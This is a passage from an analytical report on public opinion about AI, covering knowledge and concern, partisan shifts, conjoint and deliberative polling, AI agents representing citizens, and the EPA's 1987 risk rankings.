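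The link between knowledge and concern also depends on how far science can settle the question. Scientists largely agree that modified food is safe to eat, so a person who learns more biology has a clear conclusion to move towards. Learning physics can't settle whether a country should build nuclear power stations, because that also depends on costs, alternatives and how much risk people will accept. Even with modified food, many objections have little to do with genes, such as a dislike of large agricultural companies or of heavier herbicide use. Someone could answer every question on a genetics quiz correctly and still hold both objections.

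## Whether knowing more about AI raises or divides concern

Few AI surveys include science quizzes like those researchers used for nuclear power and genetically modified food. Most ask people whether they have heard of AI, how often they use it or how well they think they understand it, and researchers often treat any of these as a measure of knowledge. Whether informed people worry less about AI can therefore depend on which measure a survey uses.

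Dreksler and colleagues conclude from their review that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic overall but can be more worried about particular risks or uses. They warn that most of the surveys behind this conclusion rely on respondents' own assessments of their knowledge.

### Having heard of AI

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that only 2% of Americans had never heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT by August 2025. Asking people whether they have heard of AI no longer separates the informed from the uninformed, though asking about a particular use still can. In a survey of more than 4,000 British adults in late 2022, people who knew more about facial recognition were less likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. People who were more aware of targeted advertising were also more concerned about it, while those more aware of AI in science,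 education and health care viewed these uses more favourably.

Dreksler and colleagues describe a similar split in American surveys from 2018 and 2020. People familiar with AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. If they simply liked technology more, they should have been more supportive of the weapons too. They may have learned something about each use, or picked up the tone of news coverage, which is usually more hopeful about medicine than about weapons.

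### Using it

The link between use and attitudes is much stronger. Civiqs interviewed 10,890 members of its online panel between April and August 2025 and asked how often they used AI in their personal lives.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | AI is a good thing | AI is a bad thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 72% | 12% |
| A few days per week | 13% | 57% | 22% |
| A few times per month | 16% | 49% | 31% |
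| A few times per year | 14% | 30% | 47% |
| Never | 51% | 22% | 55% |

This table doesn't show that people will come to like AI products once they try them, because enthusiasts are more likely to use AI in the first place, and this selection could produce the whole pattern. Suppose 35 of 100 Americans think AI is a good thing, as in the survey, and 24 of those 35 use AI, as do 25 of the other 65. Then 24 of the 49 users (49%) think AI is good, compared with 11 of the 51 non-users (22%). These percentages match what Civiqs found for users as a whole and for non-users, even though using AI changed nobody's mind in this example. People who try AI and dislike it may also stop using it, which would raise approval among daily users further. Civiqs acknowledges that polling can't establish whether use causes approval, approval causes use, or something else causes both.

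For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, expecting people with more experience of ChatGPT to be less concerned about AI. They list experience, trust in science and a preference for caution over unrestricted innovation among the main variables associated with concern. Someone who trusts science and dislikes restrictions may try a chatbot early and also worry less about it, so these attitudes could partly explain the link between experience and concern. Palm and colleagues also treat experience as a sign of knowledge, although people can use a chatbot every day without learning how it works.

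The pattern for individuals doesn't hold across age groups. In the Civiqs survey, 68% of adults under 35 had used a chatbot, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over, but 18% of each group trusted AI to be safe. In January 2023, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 51% of those over 55. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that by February 2026, young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. If using AI improves opinions of it, something else has outweighed that effect among young adults, who use it most.

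One possible explanation is fear for their jobs, since people who find AI useful can worry about it for that reason. da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which half of college graduates used AI regularly, yet graduates were also the most worried about losing work to it.

The national trend can't show whether using chatbots improves people's opinions of AI. The share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), while general concern stayed level or rose. But even if use caused the entire 27-point gap between users and non-users in the share who think AI is good, a 16-point rise in use would raise that share among all adults by only about four points (0.16 × 27). Bad news about AI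 could easily offset a change of that size.

### Feeling informed

In May 2023 YouGov asked British adults how well they understood the issues around AI and what impact they expected it to have. Dreksler and colleagues report the results.

| Claimed understanding | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| A fair amount | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| Not very much | 15% | 35% | 50% |
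| None at all | 5% | 28% | 67% |

Optimism and pessimism about AI both rise with how well people say they understand it, so the main difference is that people who feel informed are more likely to have an opinion. Their opinions are also more likely to be favourable. Among respondents who took a side, 48% of those most confident in their understanding were optimistic, compared with 15% of the least confident.

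Dreksler and colleagues suggest that people move from neutrality towards optimism as they learn more about AI. That may be right, but YouGov compared different people at one point in time and didn't track whether anyone's views changed as they learned. Dreksler and colleagues also describe the most confident group as the most polarised because so few were neutral. That differs from knowledge polarisation, which would require groups with different values to move apart. British Conservative and Labour supporters had similar views, as 18% and 20% were optimistic, and 39% and 35% were pessimistic.

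Some people who say they understand a subject don't. In 2022, 6% of respondents told Ipsos that they knew "a great deal" about a political candidate it had invented, and another 6% claimed to know "a fair amount". If few people understand AI well, respondents who falsely claim to could make up a large share of those who say they do.

### Factual tests

Studies that test people's knowledge differ on whether those who know more about AI see less risk in it. Palm and colleagues cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which knowledge was associated with expecting automated decisions to be useful, but not with views on their risks or fairness. People may learn what a system can do, and so change what they hope for from it, without learning whom it will harm.

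The tests can also be too crude to identify who knows the subject. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction techniques, a fixed set of rules, or a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. People could earn 50 cents for a correct answer, but only 24% correctly chose prediction. Blind guessing would have produced 33%, so some people must have chosen a wrong answer because they thought it was right. Some of the 24% probably guessed, so this one question is a poor way to separate informed people from uninformed people.

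The same people did no better on automation. Only about 12% guessed the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and more than half guessed too high. Most also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and someone who is wrong about robots today may still be right about employment in ten years, so these results don't show that ignorance causes the pessimism.

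### Experts and the public

People who work with computers tend to view AI more favourably than other people do. In the 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 58% of Americans with programming or computer science experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without it. Palm and colleagues cite a comparison in which graduate students in computing and analytics were more confident and positive about AI than American adults were. Selection is again an obvious explanation, because people who dislike a technology are less likely to study it.

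It isn't clear whether AI experts or the public worry more about extinction. In 2023 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, while American adults gave 15% in the Rethink Priorities survey. The researchers' question had no time limit and included permanent disempowerment, so their figure should have been higher. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction from AI by 2100, AI specialists gave a median of 3% and college graduates 2%.

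These two comparisons used different kinds of respondents and different questions, and nobody has given AI researchers the version with odds and examples that sharply lowered the graduates' estimate. Until someone asks both groups the same question in both formats, it is unsafe to claim either that the public fears extinction more than experts do or that experts fear it more.

Expertise isn't a measure of knowledge alone either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that understanding the technical problems could raise researchers' estimates, while their choice of career could lower them. Researchers' median estimate of 5% may reflect both effects.

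### An experiment with 11,418 people

The largest recent experiment on AI opinion comes close to testing whether knowledge changes views. In this preregistered study, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 3,979 Americans, 3,701 Germans and 3,738 Italians in October and early November 2024. After answering factual questions, most participants read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician about AI and automation.

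The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In a third, balanced statement, a politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. A control group read no statement. None of the statements explained how AI works or gave the right answers to the earlier questions, so the experiment measures the effect of political argument rather than knowledge.

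The table shows changes in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says politicians should intervene (64% in the control group) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition (45% in the control group) | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The statements had their largest effect on the reasons people gave. Participants became more likely to mention job losses as a public problem. Pro-market arguments also became more common, by 8.3 points after the optimistic statement and 2.9 after the balanced one. Some of this may be repetition of the statement, since participants had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. When Battiston and colleagues asked how likely people were to lose their own jobs to technology, the answers did not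 differ significantly between the groups.

Support for particular policies only partly matched the statement participants had read. Participants could choose any number of nine policies. The pessimistic statement clearly raised support for taxing robots compared with the optimistic one. Support for innovation tax credits rose by 3.3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.6 after the balanced one. But all three statements raised support for redistribution by similar amounts, and perhaps for regulation and education too. An argument for leaving technology alone should not increase support for a minimum wage or unemployment benefits, so perhaps reading anything about AI and work made people choose more policies.

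The comparison with the control group also has a weakness. That group had 3,304 people, while the others had between 2,650 and 2,773. If Battiston and colleagues assigned equal numbers to each group, up to a fifth of the people assigned to read a statement are missing, perhaps because they gave up on the comprehension questions. People who persist with such questions may care more about politics. Comparing the optimistic and pessimistic groups largely avoids this problem, and those groups still differ by 9.3 points on whether politicians should intervene.

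Knowledge, political ideology and country did not significantly change the effect of the statements. This is weak evidence against the idea that informed people use arguments about AI mainly to defend their own side, because the question on ChatGPT separates people by knowledge so poorly. The statements also tended to weaken people's earlier views. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention among people who had started out pessimistic, and the other two raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had started out optimistic.

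The researchers used petitions to measure behaviour, which surveys rarely do. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org, but only about 3% did when given a link at the end. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI makes people less willing to act is too broad, because the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, and the researchers couldn't match actual signatures to the statements people had read.

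About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and the groups no longer differed on whether politicians should intervene or on any specific policy. If the groups kept their relative sizes, the margin of error for comparing the pessimistic group with the control group was about five points. The follow-up could probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but it could have missed an effect half that size.

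### An audience that chose to come

The Harvard event of March 2026 gave people more information than those statements did, but its audience was unusual. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the paper about the event, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A physicist at the university then presented him with counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

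The reported rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
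| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One explanation is that the well informed had heard the arguments before and had already made up their minds. But if those arguments usually persuade people, the well informed should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and how much people had heard before the event was not significantly related to their initial estimates. This may be because the newcomers were unusually worried for newcomers, since they had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

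The organisers also waited until after the event to ask about prior exposure. People shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand, while those unmoved by it might have rated themselves as more expert. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unpersuaded, the increase among those who stayed is higher than it would have been for the whole audience.

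The audience was unusual even before the talk, when 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. A poll of the audience alone would have greatly overestimated agreement among students at the same university. To measure how the talk affects the general public, researchers would have to draw a random sample, pay a randomly chosen part of it to attend, and compare those people with the rest.

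### Is AI becoming partisan?

Pew's question about concern and excitement gives the longest comparison between the parties. The figures show the share of each party that was more concerned than excited. They come from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*; from Dreksler and colleagues; and from Roser, who cites Pew's report of September 2026.

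| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| Summer 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

The seven-point gap in 2026 is outside sampling error, which is at least 3.5 points if each party had about 1,600 respondents. The 20-point swing since 2023 is far outside it.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar change on extinction. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In another poll that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

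The parties were 24 points apart on YouGov's question about risks but only 7 apart on Pew's. Counting only the strongest answer can widen a gap, because it leaves out Republicans who think the risks are somewhat serious. A journalist could cite YouGov's poll to argue that AI is now a party issue, or Pew's to argue that it still isn't. The safer finding is that Democrats are more worried than Republicans, since both polls show it.

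The parties still agree on some goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, a share too large to come from one party alone. In the same poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

The parties differ more on whom they trust to regulate AI and on how important they consider American leadership in it. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In Anderson and Bishop's survey, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats' doubts about their own government are new, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and probably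 have more to do with who runs it than with AI. American leadership in AI is extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### Knowledge or time?

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021. Between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT introduced millions of people to AI, concern rose by about the same amount in both parties, 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The parties moved apart only afterwards, when Democrats became the more worried party. This doesn't fit the explanation that people became divided because they learned more about AI and judged it by fixed values, which should have widened the Republicans' original lead.

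The timing better fits the idea that people follow their party. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and has promised American dominance in AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, but that Democrats' views have since become much worse and Republicans' have improved. Leaders may also follow voters. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Democratic politicians were adopting anxiety about AI as a theme for the 2028 election. Pew had found Democrats more worried months earlier.

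A rival explanation is that Democrats have more to lose from AI. *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports that the counties whose workers are most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. This could explain why Democrats grew more worried as AI became better at office work. It doesn't easily explain why concern among Republicans fell by ten points between 2023 and 2026, while AI was improving and moving into more workplaces.

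None of these polls reports whether the party gap is wider among people who know more about AI, so knowledge may still matter alongside party loyalty. Those who follow the news would be the first to learn which side their party has taken, and they would probably also do better on a quiz. Pew could test this by adding a few factual questions to its next survey. With about 800 people in each of four groups, high and low scorers from each party, the margin for the difference between the two party gaps is

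1.96 × √(4 × 0.25/800) = 0.069

or 6.9 points. A survey of that size could tell a gap of 3 points among low scorers from one of 11 among high scorers, but it would miss anything much subtler.

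## Surveys that make people weigh costs or deliberate first

Most AI polls ask people about one policy at a time, without mentioning its drawbacks, and people are expected to answer within seconds. Having a critic help write the question, as AIPI did for SB 1047, makes the description fairer but doesn't solve these problems. Some researchers therefore make people choose between policies that each have advantages, or give them information and time to discuss it before asking their opinion.

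### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Suppose each proposal for regulating AI has two features: its purpose (safety or innovation) and who writes the rules (government or companies). A computer picks both features at random, shows a respondent two proposals side by side and records which one they prefer. After 200 choices, respondents have seen 400 proposals, about 100 of each of the four kinds. The table shows invented results for how many of each 100 they chose.

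| | Government | Companies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Innovation | 46 | 40 | 43 |
| Average | 53 | 47 | 50 |

The weight of safety is 57 − 43 = 14 points, and the weight of government is 53 − 47 = 6 points. Because the computer picked the features independently, safety proposals came from government as often as innovation proposals did, so the 14 points can't be due to who wrote the rules. The table also shows that people chose safety rules written by companies more often than innovation rules written by government, so safety mattered more to them than who wrote the rules. An ordinary poll could find majorities for both safety and government without showing which one people would choose if they couldn't have both.

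### What people in seven countries chose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, Lundgren and Tallberg used this method to survey 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, had rules made by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

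The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
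| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Safety affected people's choices about four times as much as either of the other features. These figures understate the preference in a direct contest because the two proposals had the same purpose in three of every seven pairs, and those pairs can't show which purpose people prefer. Among the pairs that differed, safety led by 12.5 / (4/7) = 22 points, or 61% to 39%. The same calculation gives government and international rules only 52% to 53% each.

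The experiment also gives an estimate for each complete package. With S, F and I equal to 1 for safety, technology firms and international rules, and 0 otherwise,

chance of being chosen = 0.437 + 0.125 × S − 0.029 × F + 0.029 × I

Safety rules made by governments and applied internationally rank highest, at 59%, and innovation rules made by firms and applied nationally rank lowest, at 41%. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the second package close to current American policy and conclude that it is out of step with what Americans want. Their results are good evidence of this on safety, but Americans only slightly preferred government to firms and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

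Support differed much more between packages when respondents had to choose. They also rated every proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the best and worst packages averaged about 4.8 and 4.5, so people mildly approved of nearly everything when they didn't have to choose. But the choices had no "neither" option, so they can't show whether people would prefer any of these packages to no new rules.

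The smaller effects should be interpreted cautiously. Respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time, so position mattered nearly as much as safety. Random assignment prevents this from biasing the results, but the preference for the first proposal suggests that many people chose without much thought. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, although the results were similar among those who passed.

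The survey also randomised the order of the three topics to test whether it affected answers, which few AI surveys have done. Compared with when a topic came first, the preference for government was 4.0 points stronger when it came second and 2.9 points stronger when it came third. If the overall effect of 2.9 points is the average of the three positions, the effect in the first position was 2.9 − (4.0 + 2.9)/3 = 0.6 points, so people had almost no preference between government and firms until they had answered questions about another use of AI. The weight people gave to safety didn't change significantly with the order.

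Researchers still decide which trade-off people face and how to word it. As in the Harris poll on developing AI slowly or quickly, the two sides may not have been evenly matched, because respondents who chose safety gave up only "technological innovation" in the abstract. A conjoint experiment could include a specific drawback as a feature, which would make the result more useful to a legislator who expects opponents to raise it.

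### Liking every part of a law

Majority support for every part of a law doesn't guarantee majority support for the whole law. Suppose a bill requires safety tests, sets up an agency and fines companies. A third of voters can't accept the tests, another third can't accept the agency, and the rest can't accept the fines. Each part has two-thirds support, but everyone opposes the bill because it includes a part they can't accept.

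To find the smallest possible share of people who like every part, subtract from 100% the shares who don't support each one. In AIPI's 2024 polling on SB 1047, 74% supported safety measures, 73% an emergency shutdown capability and 53% a new regulator. The minimum is therefore

100 − 26 − 27 − 47 = 0%

and the maximum is 53%, the support for the least popular part. Support for the whole bill could also be higher than that, because people may accept a regulator they dislike in order to get the safety tests they want.

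A conjoint experiment helps because people judge whole packages, and researchers can check whether one feature changes the appeal of another. Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign of this. But the weight of a feature combines how many people want it with how much they care, so it isn't a count of supporters. Suppose 40% of people always choose international rules. The other 60% prefer national rules but care more about safety, so they choose by level only when both proposals have the same purpose. If half the pairs differ in purpose, these people choose the international proposal in a quarter of the contests between national and international rules. International rules then win

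0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%

of those contests, although 60% of people prefer national ones. The 61% for safety is less likely to conceal a majority on the other side, but the 52% to 53% for government and for international rules easily could.

### Deliberative polls

Conjoint experiments still record quick judgements, often about choices people have never considered. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random group, give its members balanced information, have them discuss the issue, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think with more time and better information. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), such polls often find large changes in average opinion and can bring opposing sides closer on complex policies.

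Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and give participants a questionnaire about their opinions. Participants then receive a briefing with arguments on each side and discuss it in small groups. Each group agrees on questions, which experts with competing views answer in front of everyone. After more discussion, participants fill in the same questionnaire again. A control group answers both questionnaires without taking part in the briefing or discussions.

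In November 2025 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 319 Americans took part online. An advisory committee checked the briefing, which explained what the glasses could and couldn't do and gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants could also question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing, and 57% did. An AI-assisted platform ran the video discussions, managing the speaking queue and prompting quiet participants to talk.

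| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after | Significant change in average rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users control when the glasses process and capture their surroundings | 73% | 86% | 10% | 2% | Yes, up |
| The glasses process everything and decide what to capture | 18% | 16% | 13% | 4% | Yes, down |
| Workplaces and schools set the rules on their premises | 63% | 80% | 7% | 2% | Yes, up |
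| No rules on use in public | 36% | 24% | 8% | 0% | Yes, down |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 32% | 39% | 11% | 3% | No |

Support for government rules for public places rose by seven points, but the share with no opinion fell by as much and the average rating barely changed. Many of the new supporters probably had no opinion before, so a headline about rising support for regulation would be misleading. The clearest changes were a rise in support for letting workplaces and schools set rules, and a rise in opposition to letting the glasses decide for themselves, from 55% to 73%.

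Participants also became more positive about AI itself. The share who thought it had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. At Meta's two earlier forums, this share rose in all nine national samples, by 1 to 12 points. People may have learned about uses they hadn't known about, but Meta, which sells AI glasses, helped organise the event, and another organiser's briefing might have had a different effect.

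### Who sets the agenda

Organisers can influence a deliberative poll through the briefing and which proposals they choose. Outside reviewers can correct errors and add missing arguments. But participants still choose from a restricted set of options that someone else wrote, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out.

In November 2025, a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, brought together 503 people from the United States and India. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for balance, and the partners included Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and became open to medical and financial uses if there were safeguards, such as the user approving an action before the agent completed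 it. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Those questions suit a company designing a product, but a legislator deciding whether to allow agents in hospitals at all would need different ones.

Another objection is that participants no longer resemble the public once they have studied an issue. Fishkin's purpose was to find out what people would think under better conditions, so this isn't a flaw in the method, but it does limit what politicians can do with the result. Even if 80% of informed participants support a rule, voters who never saw the briefing might not, and a politician would still have to persuade them.

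Deliberation is also expensive, which keeps samples small. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, along with control groups of 273 and 67. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of nearly 14 points on a result of 50%, so a Colorado legislator couldn't use one that small to determine whether a narrow majority supports the law.

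Moderating discussions with software makes larger samples affordable. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* says that organising face-to-face discussion for a whole country would be a massive undertaking and would probably need its own legislation. But software may deter some people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to participate when told AI would be involved, and that their reactions depended on their attitudes to AI. If people who distrust AI avoid AI-moderated discussions about AI, the results will make public opinion look more favourable to AI than it is.

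### Cheaper briefings and open invitations

Pollsters can also put a short briefing inside an ordinary questionnaire. In a University of Maryland survey, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) described AI's benefits, then concerns such as attacks on energy grids. Voice of the People (2024) asked respondents to judge arguments about a proposal to test AI programs before their release, and 86% were convinced by the argument that government has a duty to regulate AI and shouldn't wait for harm. This format reaches far more people than a deliberative poll, but respondents can't question experts or hear other participants' objections. As with the messages about jobs and children, respondents can also find an argument convincing without supporting the policy.

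Governments sometimes invite everyone to take part instead of drawing a sample. California opened its online consultation on AI to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports the strongest support for holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. An open consultation can produce proposals that no pollster thought of. But people with strong views are more likely to take part, so the results can't show how many Californians agree with these priorities.

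Citizens' assemblies also give people time to study an issue, but members usually write joint recommendations instead of only answering a questionnaire. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would address what people would do about the pace of AI after hearing the downsides, which polls on whether AI is moving "too fast" don't measure. Its organisers would face the same disputes over the briefing, but among governments with competing interests.

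### AI agents that speak for people

In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a way to get public input on policy without gathering people together (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). An AI agent interviews each person about a policy, then represents them in a written discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate "Policy Writer" agent revises a draft based on these messages. In principle, people could contribute this way to far more decisions, including technical ones, than they have time to discuss themselves.

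At first the agents represented invented people and wrote policies in ordinary prose. They agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. Anthis and colleagues therefore gave them a fixed budget to divide among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The agents then disagreed, because more money for one priority meant less for the others.

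The researchers then recruited Americans through Prolific and kept the 746 who passed an attention check. Each person went through three processes in random order, on randomly chosen AI safety topics. In one, they discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

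Anthis and colleagues, all affiliated with Google DeepMind, report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure is for one of three satisfaction measures, and the same calculation on the other two gives 58% and 40%. The agents did better on fairness, closing 82% of the gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately.

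These ratings measure how people felt about being represented, but not whether agents reach the decisions people would. Even the direct discussions had only one human, so no participant experienced a discussion with other humans in the study. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer the agents to such a discussion.

Participants can also gain influence through the instructions they give. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing invented people, Anthis and colleagues randomised the instructions as in a conjoint experiment. The final budget was closer to a person's own when their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. Anyone who learned these tactics could get more than a fair share of the budget, and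 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

Replacing people with simulations is riskier still. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, with simulations based on real survey respondents' records. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57% to 59%. In four simulated versions, support started between 29% and 70% and ended between 31% and 49% after three rounds of debate. A government relying on any of the four would have concluded that the public wanted to halt construction, when most people with an opinion wanted to resume it.

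Agents that interview the person they represent may do better, because they have more information than a survey record provides. Testing this would require a deliberative poll in which every participant also has an agent. The people and the agents could separately divide the same budget, and researchers could check whether both groups reached the same decision.

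## What opinion data should and should not decide in safety policy

Even with a perfect survey of what people want done about AI, a government would have to decide how much weight to give their wishes when specialists see the danger differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced that choice in the 1980s, after its staff compared the problems the agency worked on hardest with those they considered most dangerous.

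### What the EPA found in 1987

About 75 EPA managers and specialists spent nine months ranking 31 environmental problems for *Unfinished Business* (1987). Separate groups judged the risk of cancer, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damage to materials. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Richard Morgenstern (1987), the agency's director of policy analysis, compared their rankings with the agency's efforts and the results of national polls.

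| Problem | Risk, according to EPA staff | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Chemical accidents | Relatively high | High | Low |
| Pesticides | Relatively high | Medium | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health, low for ecosystems and welfare | Medium | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
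| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks. Chemical accidents were an exception, since the agency did little about them even though the public and the agency's staff both ranked them high.

According to the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), public concerns shaped the agency's priorities through Congress, which responded with laws that the agency then carried out. GAO, Congress's audit office, adds that the EPA had little freedom to set priorities by risk because about a dozen environmental laws each set their own standards. Some of the EPA's spending in 1987 therefore reflected what had alarmed people years earlier.

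Morgenstern thought the mismatch was "not necessarily inappropriate". The staff had ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so industrial water pollution may have looked minor because the agency had worked hard on it. Cutting that work could bring the danger back. This defence is weaker for hazardous waste, where the risks looked low even without a long history of effort. The rankings also left out the cost of reducing each risk, and a large danger that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one with a cheap remedy.

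The experts' figures also relied partly on guesswork. The staff had reasonably good data on about 30 of the hundreds or even thousands of hazardous air pollutants, and had to guess whether the rest were better or worse. They also deliberately left out whether people choose a risk, are familiar with it, or share it fairly.

### Sunstein's case for following the evidence

The report later became a weapon for people who wanted cost–benefit analysis of every environmental rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, opened with a similar comparison from the EPA. The public put indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes, at the bottom of its list of health risks, while the agency's experts ranked both high. (Two of the public's greatest fears, nuclear accidents and radioactive waste, were missing from the experts' list, so they can't count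 as disagreements.)

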